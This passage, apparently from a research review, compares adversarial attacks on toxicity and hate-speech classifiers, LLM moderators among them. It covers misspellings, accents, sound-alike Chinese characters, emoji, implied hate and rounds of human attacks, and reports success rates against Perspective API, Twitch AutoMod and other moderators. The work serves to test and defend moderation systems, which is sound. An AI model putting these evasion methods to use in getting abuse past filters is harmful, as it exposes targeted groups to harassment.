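| TextBugger | 79% | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 85% | 85% | 87% | 84% |

VIPER was the most successful program before cleaning and the least successful after the simplest cleaning step. It fooled RoBERTa nearly every time, mostly because the preprocessing didn't strip accents. RoBERTa treats an accented letter as a different symbol from the plain one, so an insult full of accents no longer matches the word it learned. The version of BERT in the same experiment strips accents automatically, and VIPER fooled it between 1% and 13% of the time.

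A success rate also doesn't measure how often people use the attack. If one evasion attempt in a thousand used accents, and every one of those succeeded, accents would add only 0.1 percentage points to the real evasion rate. The VIPER result is still useful, because evaders could discover the same gap and fixing it takes little work, but a forecast should weight the result by how often evaders use accents.

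ANTHRO's 85% doesn't predict real evasion either, although people wrote its misspellings, because the software used the classifier's scores to choose which word to change and which misspelling to use. Le and colleagues also tried choosing at random, on 200 toxic comments scored by Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. What they call precision, apparently the share of toxic comments Perspective still caught, fell from 95% to 90% when a quarter of the text was misspelled, and to 82% when half was. It fell to 12% when a search could choose from both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's misspellings. A commenter who sees only whether a message appears would probably evade the filter more often than random selection does, but less often than the search.

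ANTHRO does have an advantage over TextBugger in validity. Le and colleagues showed crowdworkers and professional annotators pairs of attacks on the same comment, and both groups tended to judge ANTHRO's version closer in meaning to the original and more likely to have been written by a person. In one pair, TextBugger changed "garbage" to "garage", a different word, while ANTHRO changed it to "gaarbage".

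The human misspellings also held up better against the spelling corrector, which learned from common mistakes and random letter changes. A classifier that reads only the sound codes had the opposite weakness. It cut ANTHRO's success rate to between 2% and 15%, but a search that could also use TextBugger's software-generated misspellings, many of which don't sound like the original words, succeeded 86% and 92% of the time on two of the tasks.

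### What spelling correctors can repair

For *NoisyHate*, Ye and colleagues put misspellings written by people into toxic comments from a public collection. They used a BERT classifier to find the word that mattered most in each comment and replaced it with a misspelling from ANTHRO's index, so the placement of the misspellings was automated.

This produced 2,120 sentences, and five crowdworkers compared each one with its original. Ye and colleagues discarded cases in which workers failed to find the altered word, which left 1,707 sentences. They kept the 1,339 (78%) that workers judged to be good substitutes. Workers rejected more than 30% of the misspellings with missing letters or with symbols, but 11% of those whose capitals spelled a second word. A misspelling that made sense where somebody first wrote it may not be a valid attack in another sentence.

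The next table gives the five types of misspelling, and how often four spelling correctors restored the original word.

| Type | Example | Google | Bing | pyspellchecker | NeuSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | stuppppid | 70% | 41% | 54% | 29% |
| Missing letters | stupd | 75% | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 5tupid | 32% | 43% | 81% | 45% |
| Mixed capitals | sTuPId | 93% | 94% | 95% | 87% |
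| Capitals that spell a second word | repubLIEcans | 95% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| All types | | 76% | 63% | 73% | 58% |

The correctors look good on capitals partly because Ye and colleagues converted the output to lower case before checking it. Correcting "repubLIEcans" to "republicans" also removes the insult. For the other types of misspelling, the best corrector varied. Google did best on repeated and missing letters and worst on symbols. The overall figures therefore depend on the mix of types. Ye and colleagues evened out that mix because repeated letters would otherwise have dominated.

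The free program pyspellchecker came second overall, perhaps because it always returns a guess, even one that is unlikely to be right. In real use, such a guess might turn an unusual name or an innocent typo into an insult. The test included only toxic comments, so it couldn't measure how often this would happen.

### Perspective API's old weaknesses

Perspective gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and made it free to use. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. Researchers also often tested attacks on it. In 2022, Ye and colleagues rescored four attacks that earlier papers had reported as successes.

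| Change to the comment | Original score | Attacked, as first published | Attacked, in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" to "idiiot" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| "moron" to "mo.ron" | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| One letter of a swear word | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Altered letters in a politician's name | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all four attacks worked when researchers published them, but none worked in 2022. Four examples are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an attack can remain famous after it stops working.

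Newer misspellings still reduced detection. At the same threshold, Perspective caught 81% of NoisyHate's comments in their original spelling and 67% with one word misspelled. A RoBERTa classifier caught 91.5% of the originals, the best result, but at most 56% of the misspelled versions. A developer choosing between the two on clean text would have picked the one that caught fewer of the misspelled comments.

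Outsiders can't tell whether Jigsaw fixed the old attacks individually or the scores rose as a side effect of other changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a large collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. An attack success rate against Perspective is therefore meaningful only if the date of the test is given.

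Researchers won't be able to test new misspellings on Perspective after December 31, 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to check old results on those texts, but not to score a misspelling that isn't among them.

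### Users' misspellings on live platforms

Streamers on Twitch, a live-streaming site, can filter their chat with a tool called AutoMod. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it by sending messages to their own closed channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful messages, but when the researchers added slurs to a set of messages it had missed, it caught them all. A filter that depends so heavily on particular words gives people a strong reason to misspell them, and the researchers found AutoMod "quite brittle" to changes that preserved the meaning.

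Kaushik and colleagues found that when Roblox's chat filter masked a word, players respelled it by sound, dropped letters or put in digits. Some players tried one variant after another and commented on the results. These attacks are adaptive, but the player learns only whether each attempt was masked. ANTHRO's search uses an exact score, while NoisyHate's misspellings do not respond to the classifier under test. The researchers stopped reading when they found no new techniques, so the study describes what players do without estimating how often it works. They recommend catching respelled words with approximate matching and regularly updated lists of code words, and keeping language models for harder problems such as grooming.

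People's use of altered characters varies by language and community. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* reports that only 0.3% of the distinct toxic expressions on Reddit (about two of 606) used substituted characters, compared with 5% on Weibo. Abbreviations such as "stfu" were more common than substitutions on both sites. These are minimum figures because the researchers looked for disguised expressions only in posts that their own detector had recognized as toxic.

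In the same study, slang, abbreviations, substitutions and emoji made up 40% of the distinct toxic expressions on Weibo but appeared in 69% of the toxic posts (16,700 of 24,311), because people reuse the popular ones. The overlap test for ANTHRO counted distinct misspellings, not how often people use them, so it is a poor measure of how much abuse each program's misspellings would cover.

The researchers also tried several detectors on Weibo posts they had labelled by hand. Perspective caught 58% of the toxic posts and OpenAI's moderation service caught 12%. The language model DeepSeek-V3, given a definition of toxicity and five worked examples in its instructions, caught 80%. The missed posts included plain abuse in unfamiliar fan slang as well as deliberate disguise, so misspelling accounts for only some of the misses.

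### Sound-alikes and altered characters in Chinese

Chinese gives writers more ways to disguise a word, because many characters sound the same or nearly the same. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, argue that generated tests cover the easy part of this problem. Software typically swaps characters whose pronunciations match exactly, ignoring tone, while users also choose characters that sound only roughly alike. The researchers collected 500 real comments with sound-alike replacements from the social network RedNote. Half were offensive, and the rest contained jokes or accidental typos.

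The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged 19 of the harmless ones. GPT-4o missed 141 and wrongly flagged 6. The models did worst when users replaced one Chinese character with another, and much better when users substituted Latin letters or digits. One likely reason is that letters and digits stand out in a Chinese sentence, whereas swapped characters can produce a sentence that looks innocent. For example, one comment calling somebody an idiot reads as a remark about a building sheltered from the wind.

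Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its misses to 157, because it reasoned carefully about the innocent reading of the comments. Giving it the pronunciation in Latin letters alongside each comment cut the misses to 125. That suggests the disguise caused some of the failures, but the test has no undisguised versions of the same comments, so we can't tell how many. All these models are at least a year old.

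Newer models have trouble with altered characters too. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Software either split Chinese characters into their visible parts or replaced parts with similar shapes from other scripts. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them correctly. The models changed 24% of the decisions they had got right on the original text.

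Overall accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, because the models also got some texts right that they had previously got wrong. Suppose a model labels 65% of the original texts correctly, about the average in a smaller part of the test. If it then gets 24% of those wrong, its accuracy falls by about 16 points, so it must have gained about 11 points on texts it had previously got wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of this instability. After the changes, the models missed more harmful texts (up 6 points) and also flagged more harmless ones (up 5 points).

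Wang and colleagues altered the key words, the surrounding words or both. The models lost 23% of their correct decisions when only the key words were altered and 18% when only the surrounding words were, so part of the loss came from the text looking strange. Warning the models about disguised characters helped by only one or two points. The researchers chose alterations that people could read, but did not measure how often people use them. Like VIPER's test, this one shows a weakness in current models but not how much real evasion depends on it.

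Normalization can help here, as it does in English. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes software that restores disguised Chinese words using a network of sound-alike characters and a list of toxic words. This is much like using ANTHRO's index in reverse, to get from the misspelling back to the original. For Korean, *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that training on pairs of plain and disguised sentences made classifiers better at recognizing disguised abuse without worsening their results on plain text. Because the disguises came from rules, the gain may not carry over fully to disguises that users invent.

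### Rewriting until something gets through

Most of these tests give the attacker one fixed disguise per text. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) uses software to rewrite a harmful text repeatedly in ways meant to resemble human evasion. The attack success rate, counting only rewrites that remained readable, averaged 80.3% against leading language models used as moderators and 91.2% against smaller open models. The repeated attempts make the test more like what the Roblox players did, although software still wrote the attacks.

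Readability limits how heavily an evader can disguise a text. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) examines coded spellings and expressions for COVID-19 misinformation at five levels of disguise. Across seven language models, heavier disguise made the texts harder to detect but also harder to understand. However, the study used language models in place of human readers, and people who share a community's slang may understand a disguise that a model cannot.

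## People and algorithms changing words in the same film reviews

People who attack a classifier can usually write whatever they like, while most attack software swaps words, so a difference in their results could come from the attacker or the kind of attack. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by restricting people to word swaps too. They let 43 crowdworkers replace single words in existing film reviews, but not add or delete any, and ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews. The target was a RoBERTa classifier that correctly labelled 93.8% of unaltered test reviews as positive or negative.

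After every edit, the workers saw how the classifier's confidence had changed, and coloured highlighting showed which words influenced it most. They were told to keep the review's meaning and grammar intact. They had to try at least 15 versions of each review, and they earned a flat $12.40 whether or not they succeeded.

The programs included TextFooler, Genetic, BAE and SememePSO. Genetic keeps a pool of altered versions of a review and develops the most promising ones. BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit a gap in the text. SememePSO picks words that share basic units of meaning with the originals and tries many combinations.

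| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Approximate valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |

The success rate is the share of all attacked reviews that the classifier mislabelled. A separate group of readers, three or four per text, then rated the sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The sentiment counted as kept if the average rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. The last column is the product of the other two.

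That product is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3 and did not report how many came from each attacker. Readers did not rate those texts as positive or negative overall, so a strict count would treat them as invalid. If ten of them were among the workers' 83 successes, the workers' valid success rate would be 25% instead of 28%. With only 170 reviews, the sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way, so people, Genetic and BAE are too close to rank, but TextFooler and SememePSO are far ahead of all three.

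### Why so many human attacks changed the sentiment

The workers' attacks kept the sentiment in 58% of successes but 90% of failures. In many of the successes, the worker had probably changed the review's opinion, so the classifier's new label was correct. The workers' successes moved readers' ratings by 1.15 points on average, compared with less than half a point for each program.

The set-up made it easy for workers to change a review's meaning. They got instant feedback on whether they had changed the classifier's output, but none on whether they had changed the meaning. They also had little reason to look for subtler changes, since the task took an average of 111 minutes and paid the equivalent of less than $7 an hour. The programs could not judge meaning, but they applied their similarity rules consistently to every candidate. Mozes and colleagues also gave the task to researchers who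 work on language software, who succeeded even less often than the crowdworkers, perhaps because they took the rules more seriously.

The human attacks were not clearly better written either.

| Attacker | Fall in naturalness (five-point scale) | Texts with more grammar errors than the original | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 35% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | −0.16 (a slight rise) | 37% | 3,558 |
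| BAE | 0.20 | 92% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 0.67 | 57% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 0.17 | 22% | 140,956 |

The naturalness and query figures cover only successful attempts that kept the sentiment. None of the programs differed significantly from people in naturalness. BAE made by far the most grammar errors, as counted by an automatic checker. In one review, it replaced "dullest" with "liest", which isn't a word.

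People's real advantage seems to be that they need fewer queries, but the count of 10.9 is too low. It leaves out the queries used to highlight words, which the software did by masking each word in turn and rescoring the review. For a 200-word review, that takes 200 queries before the worker changes anything, which brings the human total much closer to BAE's.

The workers also stopped early, averaging 17.5 attempts on reviews where they failed, barely more than the required 15. Nobody knows how they would have done with 500 attempts, or how TextFooler would have done with 15. Mozes and colleagues suggest testing the programs with the same small number of attempts as the workers.

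### Does free writing suit people better?

Before the main task, the workers did three others to learn what an attack was.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a review with a given sentiment | The classifier labelled 90% as intended |
| Write a review that fools the classifier | 80% fooled it |
| Change words in an existing review, with no rules about meaning or grammar | 86% fooled it |
| Change words while preserving meaning and grammar (the main task) | 49% fooled it |

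People succeeded 80% of the time when they wrote freely, 86% when they could only swap words, and 49% when their swaps also had to follow rules about meaning and grammar. The steep drop came with those rules, not with the restriction to single words, so these rates don't show that people's strength lies outside word substitution. The 86% is not impressive in itself, because it includes swaps that simply reversed the opinion.

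The 80% has a similar problem, because it includes every text that the classifier mislabelled, even if readers would have disagreed with the writer about its sentiment. The workers could also check the classifier's answer as they wrote, and they could choose a mild or mixed opinion, whereas in the main task they had to work with the original reviewer's opinion. Mozes and colleagues treated these texts as practice and did not analyse them further.

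Free writing succeeded 80% of the time, but without a check on whether those successes were valid. If more than 35% of them were, free writing beat the workers' own 28% valid success rate, because 80% × 35% = 28%. That seems likely, though nobody has established it. Even if all of them were valid, people would still have succeeded less often than TextFooler. The case for free writing therefore has to rest on the kinds of attack people produce, not on how often they succeed in an experiment like this.

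*Adversarial GLUE*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, provides some evidence for that. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, was built from 14 attack methods and several sets of human-made examples. In one task, a model must decide whether one statement follows from another. The language model DeBERTa got between 52% and 58% of the whole set right for this task, but only 23% of the examples that people had written to fool a model. However, those writers had worked through several rounds against models retrained on their earlier attacks, so practice and harder-to-fool models may explain part of the difference. The task is also very different from filtering messages.

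### How many generated word attacks are valid?

TextFooler's 92% valid success rate seems surprising given earlier results for the same program. Morris and colleagues asked readers whether its changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". In one review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

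They then found out how similar two words, and two sentences, had to be before readers generally agreed that the meaning was the same. When they built those limits into TextFooler, along with a grammar checker, its success rate on long film reviews fell from 85% to 14%. Removing the rules one at a time shows which of them mattered:

| Rules in force | Success rate on long film reviews |
|---|---|
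| All three | 13.9% |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0% |
| Without the sentence similarity limit | 45.0% |
| Without the word similarity limit | 87.1% |

The grammar check made almost no difference once the other two rules were in place. An evader would therefore gain very little from ignoring grammar, and the fall in success came almost entirely from requiring the changes to preserve meaning.

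Estimates of how often TextFooler produces valid successes on film reviews therefore run from 14% to 92%. The classifiers differed, but the gap is probably mainly due to how the studies defined validity. Mozes and colleagues asked whether readers still saw the review as positive or negative, while Morris and colleagues required it to keep its meaning. A review that mentions a sappy motorbike has lost some of its meaning but may still be recognizably favourable. Morris and colleagues' strict limits also stop TextFooler from making some changes that readers would have accepted, so 14% is not the share of its original successes that were valid. The higher figure is more relevant to filters, because the label is what matters for them.

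The same work casts doubt on the ranking of the programs. In Mozes and colleagues' results, Genetic appears much weaker than TextFooler, at 38% against 99%. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules on short reviews, the genetic search did slightly better, by 95% to 91% with loose rules and 12% to 11% with strict ones. Most of the 61-point gap may therefore come from TextFooler's looser rules about which words count as synonyms.

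#### Short texts are easier to spoil

Longer texts also give readers more clues to the original meaning. In one of the long reviews, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which would be praise on its own. The readers still rated the review as very negative because the rest of it recommended the film as a cure for sleeplessness. The 378 readers surveyed for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* saw texts of at most 50 words, which leaves less room for other clues.

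| Program | Sentiment kept, full-length reviews (Mozes and colleagues) | Correct label, texts of up to 50 words (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 86% | 84% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 86% |
| BAE | 82% | 55% |
| SememePSO | 82% | 64% |

BAE and SememePSO did far worse on the short texts, while the other two changed little. BAE may have done worse because it picks words that fit the sentence, and "dull" fits a sentence about a film as well as "brilliant" does. One such swap can reverse the opinion in a short review but may not matter in a long one. Many of the texts that people try to get past filters are short.

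The attacks did not cause every wrong answer in that survey, since 89% of answers were correct for unaltered texts. The 86% for texts altered by TextFooler was not significantly lower.

#### What AdvGLUE's readers rejected

In their paper on the AdvGLUE benchmark, Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of generated attacks either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. For TextFooler on short texts labelled by sentiment, the success rate fell from 95% to 9% after checking. An attack stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label.

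But most of the rejected attacks never reached an annotator, because Wang and colleagues' automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of all attacks. The filters removed attacks that failed to fool all three of their models, and word-swapping attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Wang and colleagues then dropped 30% to 40% of the remaining attacks because annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

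At the midpoint of each range, the automatic filters remove 70 of every 100 successful attacks. The annotators disagree about ten or eleven of the remaining 30 and give a different label to seven or eight, so about 12 survive. The annotators therefore reject about 60% of the attacks they see, and the two stages together reject about 88%.

Even 60% may be too high for generated attacks in general, because the first filter kept only attacks that changed all three models' answers. If software accidentally turns a negative review into a positive one, any good classifier will change its answer, so the attack passes the filter, while a valid attack that exploits a quirk of one model is removed. The annotators would then have seen an unusually bad selection, although the limit on changed words would have had the opposite effect.

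The annotators agreed much more about TextBugger's typos than about word swaps, and a larger share of the typo attacks survived in most tasks. Readers can recover the original word from a typo like "fo01ish", but they cannot tell that "motorbike" used to be "ride".

### Do readers notice?

A text can keep its label and still look strange. The readers surveyed for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacks and 21% of the originals. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) found a much smaller difference when annotators rated short film reviews from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it).

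| Text | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| Original reviews | 2.05 |
| Genetic | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Typos | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

The differences between the originals and the Genetic and TextFooler attacks narrowly missed statistical significance. Annotators chose 4 or 5 for 27% of all the attacks and 17% of the originals, a gap of 10 percentage points, compared with 39 in the earlier survey.

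Tonni and colleagues point out that the results look more alike if every score above 1 counts as suspicion. That rule makes about 70% of the attacks suspicious, but also 61% of the originals, so the gap between attacks and originals is still 10 points. The choice of texts may better explain why the results differ. The earlier survey deliberately included equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, and its readers grew more suspicious as the number of changes rose. Ordinary output from these programs contains fewer heavily altered texts.

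In both studies, the readers knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. People scrolling through comments aren't looking for altered words, so they would probably notice fewer of them.

They would also not have the original for comparison. Annotators who do have it judge the changes more harshly. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed annotators TextFooler's attacks beside the original texts, with the changed words marked. The annotators rated only 17% of the film reviews and 10% of a set of customer reviews "very close" to the original. Changes to names stood out most. In a review about importing cables from the US and China, for example, the software had replaced "china" with "porcelain".

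The researchers then added rules against changing names, using the wrong form of a word and switching language. They applied these rules to the 449 customer reviews that annotators had rated worst, and 247 of the new versions got a better rating. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the new rules, because most of the texts had been rated by one person, annotators often disagreed, and texts chosen for unusually bad ratings tend to get better ones the next time.

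### Whether an evader needs to look innocent

Much effort goes into making attacks inconspicuous, but Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that evaders often don't care whether their changes are noticed. Somebody who wants to get an insult past a content filter can use odd wording if the target will still understand it. Morris and colleagues had made a similar point about people who share pirated documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the text and don't mind as long as they can still read it.

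Other evaders need their text to look innocent to readers. Tonni and colleagues cite fake reviews, which readers will dismiss if they seem machine-made, and phishing emails, because companies train staff to look for clumsy language. Whether an attack counts as a success therefore depends on who the evader is writing to.

In the survey of 378 readers, participants gave the right label to 86% of TextFooler's attacks and suspected that 61.5% had been altered. A person sending abuse only needs readers to understand the message, so 86% of the attacks would be good enough. A fake reviewer also needs to avoid suspicion, which only 38.5% of the attacks did. Roughly 24% to 38.5% of the attacks met both conditions, depending on how far the two groups overlap. The upper end is more plausible if the texts that readers mislabelled also made them suspicious.

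Chen and colleagues' argument partly supports the use of generated attacks, because it implies that even clumsy ones are valid tests. But it also weakens the case for testing a content filter with synonyms. Researchers chose synonyms because they wanted changes that readers would overlook. An evader who doesn't mind being noticed can misspell an insult, put it in code or rewrite the whole sentence, so they have no reason to search hundreds of near-synonyms for one that works.

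## Hate speech written to fool a classifier over successive rounds

An evader who writes a message from scratch doesn't have to preserve anyone's original wording. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, studied this kind of attack with hate speech. They paid annotators to write posts against a live classifier, retrained it on the results, and had the annotators attack the new version. A post counted as hateful if it abused people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. (In the invented examples below, accountants stand in for such a group.)

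### Four rounds of attacks

Twenty people took part between September 2020 and January 2021, half of them only for the last four weeks. They earned £16 an hour and had training, daily meetings and feedback after each round. Most were British, under 30 and educated to at least master's level, and 55% had been targets of online abuse.

The first classifier was trained on about 469,000 posts from 11 public datasets. Annotators entered a post and immediately saw how the classifier labelled it. They tried to write hateful posts that it would miss and harmless posts that it would flag.

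| Round | What annotators were told to try | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything, using their own ideas and the classifier's responses | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 22 suggested approaches, drawn from earlier research | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | Ideas from real hateful posts, substantially changed | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
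| 4 | The same, with one target group per annotator | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the hateful and harmless rates, but only the order in its table, followed here, fits the totals.)

The overall error rate halved, but most of the improvement was on harmless posts, which evaders have no reason to write. The share of hateful posts that the classifier missed fell from 49% to 30% in the second round, then rose to 35% when annotators began taking ideas from real hateful posts.

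From the second round on, half the posts were small edits that reversed the label of another post. An annotator could turn "Accountants are ruining this town" into "Potholes are ruining this town" or "Accountants aren't ruining this town". A classifier that relies only on the word "ruining" will wrongly flag both edits. The annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's response, so the rates for the later rounds combine adaptive and non-adaptive attacks.

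The annotators also became more skilled, so the falling rates may understate how much the classifier improved. To compare the versions on equal terms, Vidgen and colleagues tested each on posts held back from every round. About half of these posts came from annotators whose work was not in the training data. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

| Classifier | Round 1 posts | Round 2 posts | Round 3 posts | Round 4 posts |
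|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any retraining | 45 | 54 | 66 | 61 |
| After training on round 1 | 90 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| After training on rounds 1 and 2 | 91 | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| After training on rounds 1 to 3 | 92 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

Training on the first round doubled the score on first-round posts but did not raise the score on fourth-round posts. Training on the second round raised the score on fourth-round posts from 61 to 75, although nobody had written those posts yet. The second round introduced both the suggested approaches and the small edits, so either could explain the gain.

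### What annotators wrote, and what software could have written

The table sorts the main kinds of post by attack family. The rows on reclaimed slurs and emoji come from two related projects described below.

| Kind of post | Example | Attack family | Usual error | Could a library generate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied hatred | "I love it when the accountants go home" | Implied or coded meaning | Missed hate | No, apart from ready-made phrases |
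| Negation | "Accountants aren't a threat to this town" | Sentence rewriting | False alarm | Yes for simple sentences, but somebody must check the new label |
| Counter-speech quoting hate | "Stop saying 'accountants are vermin'" | Framing, though not misleading | False alarm | Yes, with a template |
| Reclaimed slurs | "Proud to be a bean counter" | None, because the writer isn't disguising anything | False alarm | Only from a list of human examples |
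| Unusual targets | "Potholes are vermin" | Word substitution | False alarm | Yes, from a list of targets |
| Emoji | An abacus emoji in place of "accountants" | Encoding | Missed hate | Yes, from a list of what emoji stand for |
| Altered spelling | "acc0untants are vermin" | Character edits | Missed hate | Yes |

A library could produce two of the three kinds that mainly help evaders, but not implied hatred, which was among the most successful. Across the last three rounds, the classifiers missed 46% of posts that expressed hatred indirectly, compared with 18% of threats and 25% of posts that described people as less than human. They missed 55% of posts that praised hateful people, groups or events, which need not contain an insult.

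Indirect posts rose from 15% of hateful posts in the second round to 29% in the fourth, when annotators were drawing on real forums. This suggests that real hate speech is less direct than what people invent for a test. But agreement between annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts settled the disputed labels, but some of the classifier's apparent errors on implied hatred were probably cases that people would disagree about too.

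Commercial filters also miss hate expressed in coded messages. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services. All five let through too much coded hate and wrongly flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

### How attacks differ from ordinary abuse

People write differently when they have to fool a classifier. To measure this, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, gave crowdworkers two versions of a task. In one, the workers wrote messages that would be offensive in a friendly conversation between strangers. In the other, the messages also had to get past a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Reviewers then examined 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which.

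| The message contains or requires | Ordinary offensive messages | Successful attacks, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

With only 100 messages of each kind, the differences in figurative language, knowledge and sarcasm could be due to chance. The evidence for the fall in profanity is much stronger, because Dinan and colleagues also searched all the messages for words on a list of obscenities. Such words appeared in 18% of the ordinary messages, 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary messages and 9.8% of third-round attacks.

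Crowdworkers also wrote the "ordinary" messages on request. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the two groups differ mainly in whether there was a classifier to fool, but it can't show how either group differs from abuse on a real site. The absence of profanity also reflects the particular classifier, which already recognized swear words, so messages that contained them rarely counted as successes. Attacks on a filter that overlooked swearing could contain plenty of it.

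### Old attacks wear out and new ones work

Workers in Dinan and colleagues' study could score up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. They averaged 4.6 points against the original classifier, 2.6 after one round of retraining, and 1.6 after two. From the second round on, they had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one with the same message.

The researchers then let workers reply to a conversation instead of writing a standalone message, and the average rose to 2.9. Workers could now be offensive by implication. When one person said they loved to read, a worker answered that reading the menu doesn't count. A classifier that sees only the reply cannot identify it as an insult, and an augmentation library could not have produced it.

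In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked ten annotators to write posts containing at least one emoji that would fool a classifier trained on all four rounds of posts from *Learning from the Worst*. The success rate rose by 35 percentage points, to over 60%, which was higher than in the first round of text attacks. After the researchers retrained the classifier on about 2,000 posts with emoji, the rate fell by 24 points. A further round of retraining lowered it by only one more point. The classifier's low error rate at the end of the text rounds did not predict how it would handle emoji.

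### Turning known failures into templates

With templates, people can use what they know about classifiers' mistakes to write test patterns, and software can turn each pattern into many similar texts. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 staff at 16 organizations that deal with online hate and reviewed earlier research. They listed 59 things a classifier should be able to handle and turned 29 of them into tests. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful posts, and the other eleven contain harmless posts that resemble them.

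Most of the test posts come from templates, which are sentences with a blank. Software fills the blank in "I hate ___" with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, to make seven hateful posts. "I love ___" gives seven harmless posts, each one word different from its hateful counterpart. Five annotators checked each post, and the researchers removed every template that had produced a disputed label. The finished set has 3,728 posts.

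The first results, from 2020 and early 2021, were poor. Perspective API correctly labelled 90% of the hateful posts but only 48% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, correctly labelled 87% of the harmless posts but only 9% of the hateful ones. The next table uses figures from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) to compare Perspective's errors on six of the tests with those of Llama-3, an open language model.

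| Test | Correct label | Perspective, 2020 | Llama-3, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Harmless | 84% wrong | 94% wrong |
| Condemning hate without quoting it | Harmless | 82% wrong | 80% wrong |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 72% wrong | 71% wrong |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 96% wrong | 37% wrong |
| Spaces added between letters | Hateful | 26% wrong | 8% wrong |
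| Digits in place of letters | Hateful | 32% wrong | 6% wrong |

The Llama-3 figures are averages over several definitions of hate speech that the researchers put in the model's instructions. Llama-3 was much better than Perspective at recognizing hate speech despite altered spelling, but no better at handling counter-speech or reclaimed slurs.

Models from 2026 have closed most of this gap. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four inexpensive language models from Chinese developers in September. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless posts, was between 95% and 97%, while Perspective's 2020 figures average 69%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which scored lowest of the four, still correctly labelled 84% of the posts that quote hate to condemn it.

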